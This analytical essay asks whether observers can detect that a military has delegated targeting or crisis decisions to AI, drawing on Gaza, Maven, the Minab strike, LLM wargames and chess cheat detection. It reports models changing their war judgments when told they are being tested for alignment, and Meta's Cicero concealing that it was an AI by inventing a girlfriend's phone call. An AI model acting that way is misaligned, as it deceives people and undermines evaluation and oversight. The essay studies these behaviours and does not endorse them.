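The army rejected the account. It said it used no AI system to identify terrorist operatives, only information-management tools for analysts, according to International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) summarised the army's position as saying that the output was advisory and humans made the key decisions.

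Part of the army's response is compatible with what the officers said, because the army was describing its rules and they were describing practice. But the army also denied that any such system identified operatives. That conflicts with the officers' account, so one side must be wrong or using the words very narrowly. The officers are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their claims. However, six people with first-hand experience gave an account that fits the army's own admission about speed and is specific enough to be embarrassing if false.

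If the officers' accounts are right, the Israeli army formally required human approval but had effectively delegated the identification of militants to Lavender, an AI system. The officers reportedly knew that Lavender was wrong about one person in ten. Checking a target's sex would catch women marked by mistake but not men.

Response times would not have helped an outsider judge how far the army had delegated these decisions. A third system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the army when a marked man came home, often to his family, so the delay between marking him and bombing him would have depended largely on when he went home rather than on how long the review took.

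A book written under a pseudonym gave a clearer hint. Its author, who turned out to head an important Israeli intelligence unit, complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, and wanted technology to remove it. This shows that a senior officer thought approval itself caused delay, though it doesn't prove that the army removed the bottleneck.

### Maven and the twenty people

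The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It puts satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets, and ranks the aircraft or batteries that could strike them. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) calls it a decision-support system. The version she studied sends each strike request up the chain of command for approval.

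A much-repeated claim about Maven's speed is that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps had about 20 people in its cell, while the earlier one had drawn on more than 2,000. A rival might infer from this 99 percent reduction in staff that software now makes 99 percent of the decisions.

Software that speeds up data gathering and image analysis could also explain the drop from 2,000 staff to 20. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the Maven project, as saying that before such technology, analysts spent about 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. If his rough figure applied to the Iraq cell, software that only gathered the data would cut the staff to 3 percent of 2,000, or 60,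 without making any judgements. Cutting the staff further to 20 would require analysts to work three times faster, and software that highlights what to look at in an image could plausibly make that possible.

The comparison is also weaker than it sounds. Probasco drew on watching one exercise and on interviews with people in the corps, the Pentagon and the contractors, most of whom had reason to be proud of the system. The result came from a series of exercises against practice targets. Kreps warns that exercises may overstate readiness if they lack the stress and unpredictability of a real enemy. The figure of 20 covers only the targeting cell, not the engineers from at least 21 companies who helped build and adjust the software.

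The Army's goals for Maven are more relevant to delegation than the comparison with Iraq. Probasco reports that Army leaders want units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting targets they dismiss as well as targets they choose. In a cell of 20, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Spending half an hour on each decision would take 500 people. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that, by the Pentagon's own data, Maven correctly identifies objects only about 60 percent of the time. The cell would therefore have to catch many mistakes with only 72 seconds for each decision.

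### The American strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but doesn't explain how it made the comparison. According to the White House count cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, which 22 officers could have reviewed by spending half an hour on each target.

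The Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on Maven's performance, but Al-Monitor (2026) reasoned from the steady pace of the strikes that "it can be assumed" the system's speed had played a central role. Officials' statements largely supported this. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, said on 11 March that AI tools were sifting vast amounts of data in seconds. Months later, officials involved in a Pentagon inquiry said Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times.

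So outsiders were right to infer from the pace that the Americans were relying on AI. Inferring that AI was choosing what to attack would have been a much bigger step. Cooper said humans kept the final authority over what to strike and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. His claim is about formal delegation, and as a commander he had every reason to make it, but no published account contradicts it.

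Reports disagree about how many targets the software found on its own. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, the Anthropic language model built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 on the first day. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of sets of coordinates. But Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the military used AI mainly for unknown or moving targets, and that people had chosen the fixed ones in advance. These accounts may be consistent if Maven was ranking sites from lists that analysts had fed into it, so that "suggesting a target" meant moving an existing entry to the top of the list.

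### The school in Minab

One strike on the first day shows how unreliable early judgements about AI can be. Two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound.

AI was initially suspected of causing the strike on the elementary school. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. Futurism's *US Military Investigating Whether AI Was Involved in Bombing Elementary School* reported that the military was by then examining whether AI was to blame, although officials already called the strike "human error". According to a preliminary finding, Centcom officers had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense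 Intelligence Agency. On 18 March Albergotti reported that former officers and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts for missing the school or failing to record it. He thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search would have turned up the school.

The Decoder later reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and written a note about them in a system that wasn't connected to the main target database. Analysts reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody corrected the entry.

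In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry put some of the blame back on the use of AI. They told Bloomberg that the causes included old intelligence, a rushed timetable, cuts to the teams that try to prevent civilian deaths, and too much reliance on Maven. Some Centcom personnel had expected the system to flag stale or inconsistent information, though it is unclear why. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for identifying flaws in the intelligence and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

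The error was first blamed on AI, then traced to a neglected database, and later attributed in part to people who trusted the AI too much. The explanation may change again, because the officials are anonymous and the Pentagon has been slow to publish its findings. In October, its leaders planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. None of the reporting shows that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school.

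If the September account is right, the officers had effectively delegated the checking of old intelligence to a system that wasn't doing it. A foreign observer could not have detected this from the strike, because a careful staff working by hand from the same database could have hit the same building. Terrible mistakes are poor evidence of delegation when militaries make similar ones without AI. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with an American strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people in October 2015, two years before Project Maven began.

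### Other reasons for a fast campaign

Target lists prepared in peacetime are probably the most important confounder in Iran. According to Albergotti, the Minab compound was likely on a list that the United States had compiled over decades and military lawyers had scrutinised. When a military works through such a list, the number of strikes on the first day depends mostly on how many aircraft and missiles it can launch, and people may have made the decisions years earlier. After three weeks the American pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate cited by Al-Monitor. Either a shrinking list or a shortage of munitions would explain the fall.

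Analysts can reduce this problem by counting only targets that nobody could have listed in advance, such as a launcher that moved that morning. The White House total included 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base. Factories don't move and could have been listed in advance, so those strikes are almost no evidence of how fast anyone was deciding.

Staff size also matters. Based on Palantir's growth claims, CSIS estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users. If only 100 of them had each spent an eight-hour shift reviewing the first day's 1,000 targets, each target could have had 48 minutes of one person's attention.

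Faster links shorten response times whether a person or an AI decides. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that Maven had replaced eight or nine separate systems and that people had been moving information between them by hand. Removing that work saves time on every target, but it doesn't help an officer decide whether to strike a launcher beside a hospital. The difference in response time between easy and hard decisions is therefore more informative than the average response time.

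Predelegation has a similar effect because it removes the wait for headquarters. If 50 battery commanders can fire on their own authority and each picks two targets a day, the military strikes 100 targets a day, yet each commander still has hours to consider each of their own. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026) proposes that commanders be able to switch between human approval and human veto as the pace and the risk of escalation change. In a military organised this way, the speed of attacks on trucks would reveal little about who would approve a strike on a nuclear site.

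Politicians can also demand speed. The pace of the opening assault on Iran, which drew attention to AI, resulted from a human decision. The Trump administration wanted the assault to be overwhelming, and officials told Bloomberg that this order left less time to finalise targets.

### What speed can support

A sharp rise in volume without a matching rise in staff is good evidence that software has taken over part of the work. If an analyst also learns the size of the staff, volume puts a ceiling on how carefully people can have reviewed each decision:

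longest possible average review = number of reviewers × hours each worked ÷ number of decisions

Cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams, for example, reduced Centcom's team from ten people to one. If that person had worked for 24 hours without a break on the first day's 1,000 targets, each target would have got 86 seconds. The original ten could have spent about 14 minutes on each. Someone who knew only the staffing figures and the number of strikes could have concluded that this check was close to meaningless, and would have been right about Minab, since nobody from the team reviewed the site. This limit on review time applies only to the stage whose staff were counted. Lawyers, intelligence analysts and commanders may still have looked at the same targets, and reviewers who started weeks earlier would have had more time.

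If officers can spend only a short time on each decision, that is evidence that the military has delegated those decisions in practice, whatever the rules require. Having enough time to think is much weaker evidence of human control, because the Israeli officers' accounts suggest that some officers may not use it.

Gaza and Iran also involved only decisions about what to hit in a war that people had already chosen to fight. A rival cannot infer from the number of those strikes who would decide to widen the war.

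## Reactions in a crisis

A government's reactions to a provocation, a threat or an offer of talks may be a better guide to who would decide to widen a war. If AI systems react differently from generals and politicians, a military that had delegated command would reveal it in a crisis, even if it hid its software well. This argument holds only if AI models behave differently from human commanders, the difference survives human approval and any training or instructions the military adds, and the rival goes through enough crises for an observer to notice the pattern.

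### Models and experts in wargames

No AI system is publicly known to have managed a real crisis, so most of the evidence comes from wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report from the American research institute RAND, drew on a game involving AI and autonomous systems. In the game, the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Yuna Huh Wong and her co-authors expected machines to be worse than people at interpreting the signals that deterrence depends on, especially those meant to de-escalate. The players also changed how autonomous their systems were in order to show resolve. If governments do the same, a rival's leaders may be increasing delegation to send a message.

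In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of the same language model run eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers scored these actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. They tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three starting scenarios. No model significantly de-escalated over a run. In the scenario that began without a conflict, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26. In some runs with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the score rose by more than half in a single day.

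This experiment had no human players in the same 14-day game, so it can't show whether sudden, unprovoked escalation distinguishes AI command from human command. Rivera and colleagues say that humans tend to be more cautious in similar games, but those games had different rules.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advise an American president in a game about a crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. For a direct comparison, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by simulating teams of experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. "About as often" means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and with 48 human teams they would have missed small ones.

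The models were not always more aggressive than the experts. In the first move, they were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let a new AI weapon do the targeting. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the simulated teams did, and their discussions kept up what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". A real war cabinet of pacifists would presumably behave differently from one of sociopaths, so decisions that stayed the same under very different leaders could be a sign of delegation to AI. But an outsider would have to observe the same headquarters under several such leaders to notice the pattern.

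In another Taiwan game, the humans were more aggressive than the AI. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes an exercise at George Mason University in which a committee of people and a committee simulated by GPT-4 faced the same Chinese pressure. The people threatened force, launched cyber operations and escorted ships through the strait, while GPT-4 mostly sought talks. The team playing China backed down against the humans, but against GPT-4 it attacked two island groups held by Taiwan as a step towards invasion. The outcome proves little about which approach works, because this was a single game, and Americans played China and heard some of the human committee's discussions. But an observer who assumed that the more aggressive committee was the AI would have been wrong in this game.

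The first premise is therefore probably true in a weak form. Models and experts differ, but the direction of the difference depends on the scenario, the model and the people. These models are also several generations old.

### Strategic styles

Models also differ from one another, and a military would use a particular one. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, measured these differences with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. After every round the match ends with a fixed probability, so a player who defects may or may not face retaliation.

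Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 moves by language models and calculated a "strategic fingerprint" for each model, which records how often it cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The differences in behaviour depended heavily on how long the matches were likely to last. When each round had a 10 percent chance of being the last, Google's Gemini cooperated on 85 percent of its moves and OpenAI's model on 88 percent. When the chance was 75 percent, Gemini cooperated on 2 percent and OpenAI's model on 96 percent. Each of these tournaments was run only once, but a gap of 94 points is unlikely to be an accident. Someone who had played the two models only in long matches could hardly have told them apart by how often they cooperated, and would have been badly surprised by Gemini in a short match.

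Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, found a similar dependence on deadlines in simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action without knowing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored all-out war as 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions of the actions.

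Claude typically escalated to a level of about 850, a threat of strategic nuclear attack, whether or not the game had a deadline, and it never started an all-out war. Gemini swung between restraint and extreme aggression. GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline, where the median of its highest level per game was 900, compared with 175 in open-ended games, which is nuclear posturing without any use of weapons. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

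In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. Gemini, its opponent, cited that restraint and forecast a conventional mobilisation. On the next turn GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which a random accident built into the simulation then turned into all-out war. An intelligence service that had profiled GPT-5.2 from its behaviour in quiet periods could have made the same mistake.

None of the three models ever made a concession, even when losing, although the game offered eight, from a minimal gesture to surrender. The most accommodating move they made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of their choices. Refusal to concede is a better candidate than aggression for a signature of AI command because it held across models and scenarios. But Payne had no human players, and such games provide data on language models, not on the people who fight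 wars, according to an article in War on the Rocks. Human leaders also hate to concede in public. In 1962 John F. Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, and most outsiders did not know about the promise for years.

Inferring delegation is harder because models differ in how readily they escalate. Suppose that in a given type of crisis, human leaders would escalate 60 percent of the time, one model 90 percent and another 30 percent. An observer who thinks the rival is equally likely to be using either model should expect escalation 60 percent of the time under delegation, the same as the human rate. A single escalation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1. Only a series of crises in which the rival escalated nearly every time, or almost never, would start to suggest delegation.

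Models show similar variety in newer tests. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for Zhipu's GLM, and nearly all of these answers recommended threats rather than use.

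The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. Averaged over the eight models, the share was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. In a sample that Jensen and colleagues read closely, a quarter of the answers written for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. A model that draws on a country's declared doctrine may well react as foreign analysts already expect that country's leaders to react, which would hide the delegation.

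### Prompts, training and human approval

An outsider can test the public version of a model, but a military will write its own instructions and may retrain the model on its own data. The second premise holds only if the model's tendencies persist after these changes.

Very small changes to a prompt can alter how a model reacts in a crisis. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were, from 0 to 100, to order a full-scale war. He varied the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. In half of the 12,800 trials, he added one sentence telling the model that it was being "tested for alignment with human values". The added sentence lowered average willingness from about 21 to about 7, and lowered it for every model.

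More importantly for an outside observer, the sentence changed which facts most affected the models' decisions. Without it, the probability of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12. An analyst might conclude from past crises that a rival's AI attacks when success is likely, but one line of text can change that pattern. A real headquarters would supply far more context than the five facts marked high or low in this task, and the extra context might reduce the effect of a single sentence.

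Militaries could also adjust a model's behaviour deliberately. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues with a small open model from the French company Mistral. Instructing the model to think about de-escalation cut its average escalation score by 57 percent. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, cut the score by up to 48 percent. They take this as a reason not to restrict military use of such models. It is also a reason to doubt that a military's AI would escalate as unadjusted models do, though they tested only one model.

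Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, may have larger effects. In the experiment by Rivera and colleagues, a version of GPT-4 without the usual fine-tuning for instructions and safety chose nuclear actions about 7 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 0.2 percent for the four fine-tuned models. Militaries already commission their own models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama that Scale AI tuned for military planning. In Drinkall's 90 simulated conflicts, the ordinary Llama ordered an average of 3.5 strikes on civilian targets per run, while Gemini ordered 0.9. He does not claim that such results predict how a model adapted for military use would behave.

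Updates may also change how a model behaves in a crisis. In 2025 Payne and Alloui-Cros described Anthropic's Claude as the most forgiving of the three models they compared, but in 2026 Payne called a later version a "calculating hawk". OpenAI's earlier model kept cooperating near the end of a match, whereas GPT-5.2 turned to nuclear weapons as a deadline approached. But Payne sees striking parallels between the two studies, and Gemini was ruthless in both. The studies used such different games that it is unclear how much of the change came from the models.

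However, some tendencies can withstand fairly strong pressure from a prompt. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to their scenarios saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This significantly increased nuclear recommendations for three of the eight models, by at most 8 percentage points. Adding a few sentences is still a mild test compared with retraining by a defence ministry.

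Human approval can also hide a model's effect on how often a military escalates. Suppose a model proposes escalation in 60 percent of crises, while commanders without AI would escalate in 40 percent. If an officer rejects one in three of the model's proposals to escalate, the military escalates in 40 percent of crises, the same rate as without AI. If the officer rejects one in six, the rate is 50 percent, and half of the difference remains.

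Little is known about whether real officers would filter out a model's habits. In the George Mason game, the human players later said that they would often have adopted GPT-4's suggestions, such as plans for evacuations and humanitarian aid, if staff or an AI had offered them. That suggests people can approve plans that reflect a model's priorities, but these suggestions were uncontroversial and the players risked nothing by endorsing them afterwards. Jensen and colleagues leave the effect of models on human decisions to future research.

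### How many decisions an observer would need

Even if a difference in behaviour survives, an observer has to see it often enough to rule out chance. Suppose the rival would escalate in 40 percent of decisions if humans made them and 60 percent if an AI system did. The observer wants no more than a 5 percent chance of inferring delegation when humans are in charge, and an 80 percent chance of detecting delegation when it exists. The usual approximation for the number of decisions needed is:

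n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the escalation rate under humans and p₁ the rate under AI. 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-curve values for the observer's chosen 5 percent and 80 percent. With p₀ = 0.4 and p₁ = 0.6, both square roots are about 0.49, so n is (2.487 × 0.49 ÷ 0.2)², or about 37.1, and the observer needs about 38 decisions.

| Escalation rate if humans decide | Escalation rate if AI decides | Independent decisions needed |
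|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 4 |
| 40% | 60% | 38 |
| 40% | 50% | 151 |

The first row uses an exact calculation because the approximation is poor for such small numbers. An extreme difference would show up after only a few decisions, but none of the comparisons with human experts suggests that one exists across crises in general. In the last row, the officer rejects one in six escalatory proposals, and this quadruples the number of decisions the observer needs.

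The figure of 38 is also optimistic, because it holds only if the observer already knows that the human rate is 40 percent. If he has to estimate that rate from the same country's behaviour before it adopted AI, he needs about 77 decisions from before and 77 from after. Histories of other countries are a poor substitute. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which studies eight models in a simulated dispute over Greenland, compares their actions with human behaviour in territorial disputes between superpowers from 1945 to 2015. That record covers many leaders and circumstances, so its average may not describe any present government.

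The decisions must also be independent, but those within one crisis involve the same leaders and the same dispute, and each depends on the last. If the correlation between any two decisions in a crisis is 0.5, ten of them provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. The observer would then need 21 crises with ten decisions each, all before the rival changed its model, its instructions or its leader. The Cold War produced only a handful of crises in which Washington and Moscow seriously feared nuclear war.

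An observer can use Bayes' rule to draw weaker conclusions from fewer cases. In this example, an escalation is 1.5 times as likely if the rival has delegated command as if it has not (60 percent against 40), and a decision not to escalate is two thirds as likely. Starting from a 20 percent chance of delegation, three escalations in five independent crises would raise it to 27 percent. Five escalations would raise it to 66 percent, but even a rival that had delegated would escalate in all five only about one time in 13.

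Minor incidents are much more frequent. In a year, an observer might collect 38 cases of fighter pilots intercepting foreign aircraft or coastguards confronting fishing boats. These would be evidence about who makes tactical decisions at sea or in the air, but not about who decides on war and peace.

### Possible signs and their human explanations

Since the rate of escalation is such a slow guide, an observer might look for stranger behaviour, which could have a higher likelihood ratio.

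Firing at a fixed threshold may be a sign that a military has delegated the decision to AI, but human commanders use thresholds too. A military might fire whenever an aircraft comes within 20 kilometres of an island, whatever else is going on that day. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* suggests that states could threaten automated attacks in response to violations of airspace or contested waters. But rules of engagement may also require human commanders to fire at 20 kilometres, and a government may stick to a line because a predictable response deters. Even if the response is automated, a sharp threshold may suggest a fixed rule more than a language model, whose answers vary.

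Identical replies to repeated provocations are ambiguous for the same reason. When Jensen and colleagues asked each model the same question five times, with the options in a different order, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. The figure was 25 percent for DeepSeek and 72 percent for Gemini. For 24 percent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A military could make its model more consistent by lowering the temperature, as Elbaum and Panter did, so machine replies may be repetitive or erratic depending on that setting. Human replies can also be repetitive, if a staff is working from a contingency plan, or erratic, if a cabinet is divided.

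If a rival keeps escalating after its opponent has pulled back, that is only weak evidence that a machine is in command. Some machines may fail to recognise restraint, which fits RAND's worry about signals of de-escalation. In one of Payne's games, Claude's written reasoning treated GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat as a sign that its resolve was cracking, shortly before GPT-5.2 escalated and won. But the people playing China at George Mason also became more aggressive towards the side that showed restraint. Human leaders can misread each other's intentions, as Jervis showed, and the Soviet war scare of 1983 showed that they can see a threat in an exercise. They may also recognise restraint and decide to exploit it.

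A very broad response could also be a sign of delegation to AI. In each turn of the George Mason game, GPT-4 made recommendations on almost everything, including evacuation, public communications and counter-propaganda, while the human players concentrated on what seemed most urgent. A government that suddenly acted on a dozen fronts within an hour might be following an AI's recommendations. It might equally have a large staff and a detailed contingency plan, or use AI only for decision support. Its responses to earlier crises can partly test whether staffing and planning explain the response, because AI is not needed to explain a broad response from a government that has always responded that way.

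Odd behaviour in a novel situation is probably the most informative sign that a rival has delegated command to AI. Just Security compares AI in command to driverless cars, which may follow the right rules in a situation where those rules make no sense. In the George Mason game, GPT-4 largely kept to its initial priorities, while the human players moved on to longer-term goals as the crisis developed. Suppose an earthquake destroys a rival's coastal radars during a standoff, and its forces respond as if an enemy had bombed them, even after pictures of the earthquake have been broadcast worldwide. Few human staffs would keep that up for long, but a frightened staff with broken communications might do so for an hour, and an outsider may not know what reports had reached it. A few people may also persist with a bad plan because admitting the mistake would end their careers.

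Just Security notes that people tend to see intention where there is none, so observers may mistake a malfunction for an order from the top. Mistaking a human error for a machine's could be just as harmful. Just Security cites research suggesting that national security experts may be more inclined to escalate after an accident, such as a shoot-down, if an AI-directed system caused it than if a human did, partly because they want to punish the rival for delegating lethal decisions. A government that wrongly blamed a machine for a radar operator's mistake might then retaliate when it would otherwise have accepted an apology.

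## Telling machine from human decisions in games, cyberattacks and radar

Governments would make fewer such mistakes if they had a tested way of telling a machine's decisions from a person's. Chess officials, computer-security researchers and radar engineers have each worked on this problem. They can sometimes check their answers, such as when a cheat confesses, a company finds the attack in its own records, or the researchers built the machine themselves.

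### Chess moves and the engine's choice

Chess programs, called engines, play better than any human, so a player can cheat by secretly consulting one. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, devised the statistical method that is now the standard way to investigate such cheating. It judges the quality of each move using a very strong engine, which *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, by Regan and Haworth, describes as "relatively omniscient".

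The method predicts how often an honest player of a given rating would choose the engine's favourite move. The engine first evaluates the possible moves in each position. If one move wins and all the others lose, nearly everyone finds it. If several moves are about equally good, even a champion will often pick a different one from the engine. A model fitted to a large number of human games turns these differences into a probability, p, that the player matches the engine in that position. Its two parameters describe how sensitive a player is to small differences between moves and how consistently he avoids bad ones. The expected number of matches is the sum of these probabilities, and the method compares it with the actual number:

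z = (actual matches − expected matches) ÷ √(sum of p × (1 − p))

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a player has exceeded expectations. Suppose a player faces 100 positions and has a 50 percent chance of matching the engine's move in each. The expected number of matches is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, so 65 matches give a z-score of 3. An honest player would do that well by luck about once in 741 attempts, according to *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2022).

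Regan (2025), in *Prof. Regan's statistical system*, puts the expected match rate at 39 percent for a weak tournament player rated 1400 and only 61 percent for a world-class player rated 2800. No single move reveals a cheat, and 61 matches in 100 would be unremarkable for the player rated 2800 but a little suspicious for one rated 2100, whose expected rate is about 50 percent.

Easy positions can make a human chess player look like a machine. A quick screening test compares a player with broad averages. Officials can then request a full test, which takes hours of computing per game and judges the particular positions the player faced. Regan writes that the most common result of the full test is that the positions were more clear-cut than usual, which often brings a high score back into the normal range. A military that keeps making the best available choice may likewise have had easy choices.

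### Error rates in chess

A z-score of 4 or more would occur by chance about once in 31,574 honest performances. The odds that a player with such a score cheated also depend on how common cheating is, so they aren't simply 31,573 to 1. Regan estimates that about one player in 5,000 cheats in person and about one in 50 online. The table applies Bayes' rule to these estimates to give the probability that a player with a score of at least 4 has cheated, depending on what share of cheats score that high.

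| Setting | Share of players who cheat | If every cheat scores 4 or more | If one cheat in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 1 in 5,000 | 86% | 39% |
| Online | 1 in 50 | 99.8% | 98% |

The same score is therefore close to proof of cheating online but leaves serious doubt at an in-person tournament. If false alarms really occur at the stated rate, the odds that a high-scoring player cheated also depend on the share of cheats the test catches. Regan argues that this share doesn't matter because a less sensitive test also gives fewer high scores to honest players, which would be true of a test that was cautious in general.

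Testing many people also produces false alarms. Prize tournaments generate nearly 100,000 player performances a year, so about three honest players should score 4 or more every year. Regan treats 2.5 as the lowest score that adds much weight to other evidence, such as a hidden phone, and 5 as the score at which statistics might be enough on their own. An intelligence service that searched the records of hundreds of foreign units for machine-like behaviour would face the same problem, and would have far less experience than Regan of how common the behaviour is.

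### Move times and occasional help

Move times can provide separate evidence. An honest player replies quickly when the move is obvious and slowly when it is hard. Someone who copies an engine takes about the same time over every move, because he has to enter the opponent's move, wait and read the answer. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) lists this near-constant delay, for example five seconds, among the signs Go players use to recognise cheats. The equivalent for a headquarters is a response time that doesn't vary between easy and hard targets.

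Online platforms also record clicks and switches between windows. If the moves give one z-score and this behaviour gives another, and the two are independent and equally weighted, Regan adds them and divides by √2. Two scores of 3.5 then combine to 4.95, a score that would occur by chance about once in 2.7 million cases. But if the two scores have a correlation of 0.5 among honest players, perhaps because someone in excellent form plays both well and steadily, the divisor becomes √3. The combined score is then only 4.04, which would occur by chance about once in 38,000 cases.

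A cheat who consults the engine only occasionally is much harder to catch. In *Chess Signatures of Play*, Turk and Polson (2026) prove that a score like Regan's doesn't change if a player's good moves shift from easy positions to hard ones while the total stays the same. A player can therefore use the engine in the hardest positions, play a little worse than usual elsewhere, and still get an honest player's score. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) cites evidence that a few well-timed engine moves have a disproportionate effect on results.

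Turk and Polson propose measuring whether a player's accuracy rises just after the position becomes difficult. They tested this on simulated matches of up to 60 games. The test caught 98 percent of players who relied heavily on an engine, typically after 14 games, but only 46 percent of those who relied on it moderately and almost none of those who used it lightly. It raised no false alarms in 400 honest matches. These results may overstate the method's accuracy, because the simulated cheaters differed from honest players in exactly the pattern it measures.

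Occasional help matters for judging delegation because a military might delegate to AI only the few decisions too fast or complicated for its staff. Its average behaviour could then still look like that of a human headquarters, even if those few decisions determined the outcome of the war.

Real chess cases seldom fully test the method. In 2022 Chess.com accused the American grandmaster Hans Niemann of probably cheating in more than 100 online games. It said that Regan agreed about several events, but it acknowledged "a lack of concrete statistical evidence" of cheating in person, according to Michigan Public's *Hans Niemann is accused of cheating in more than 100 chess games* (2022). Chess.com examined how long he took over moves of particular difficulty and how often he opened other browser windows, among other evidence, according to Popular Science's *Chess.com investigation finds that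 teen grandmaster ‘likely cheated’*. Niemann had admitted to cheating a handful of times at 12 and 16, but he responded to the wider accusations with a defamation suit, Time reported. The public therefore knows the truth about only a small part of the disputed games.

### Cicero's games of Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy resembles statecraft more than chess does, because players negotiate in private, form alliances and break them. In 2022 Meta entered its AI system Cicero in 40 online games without telling the other players it was an AI. Meta's researchers reported that no in-game message showed that an opponent believed Cicero was a machine. One player voiced a suspicion in a chat after a game, but the other players did not pursue it.

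This doesn't prove that the opponents couldn't have recognised Cicero. They had little reason to look for a machine, and a player may have had doubts without typing them. A government watching a rival for signs of AI would look harder, though it would probably also mistake more human decisions for a machine's. Cicero was also a difficult case because its designers trained it on human games and kept its moves fairly close to what people would play. A military might make an AI system similarly hard to recognise by training it on its officers' past decisions.

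*AI Deception* (2023) recounts that Cicero once went down for ten minutes during a game, which could have exposed it as an AI. When another player asked where it had been, Cicero blamed a phone call with a girlfriend. A sudden silence is fairly good evidence of a technical failure, but a plausible human excuse can make that evidence much weaker.

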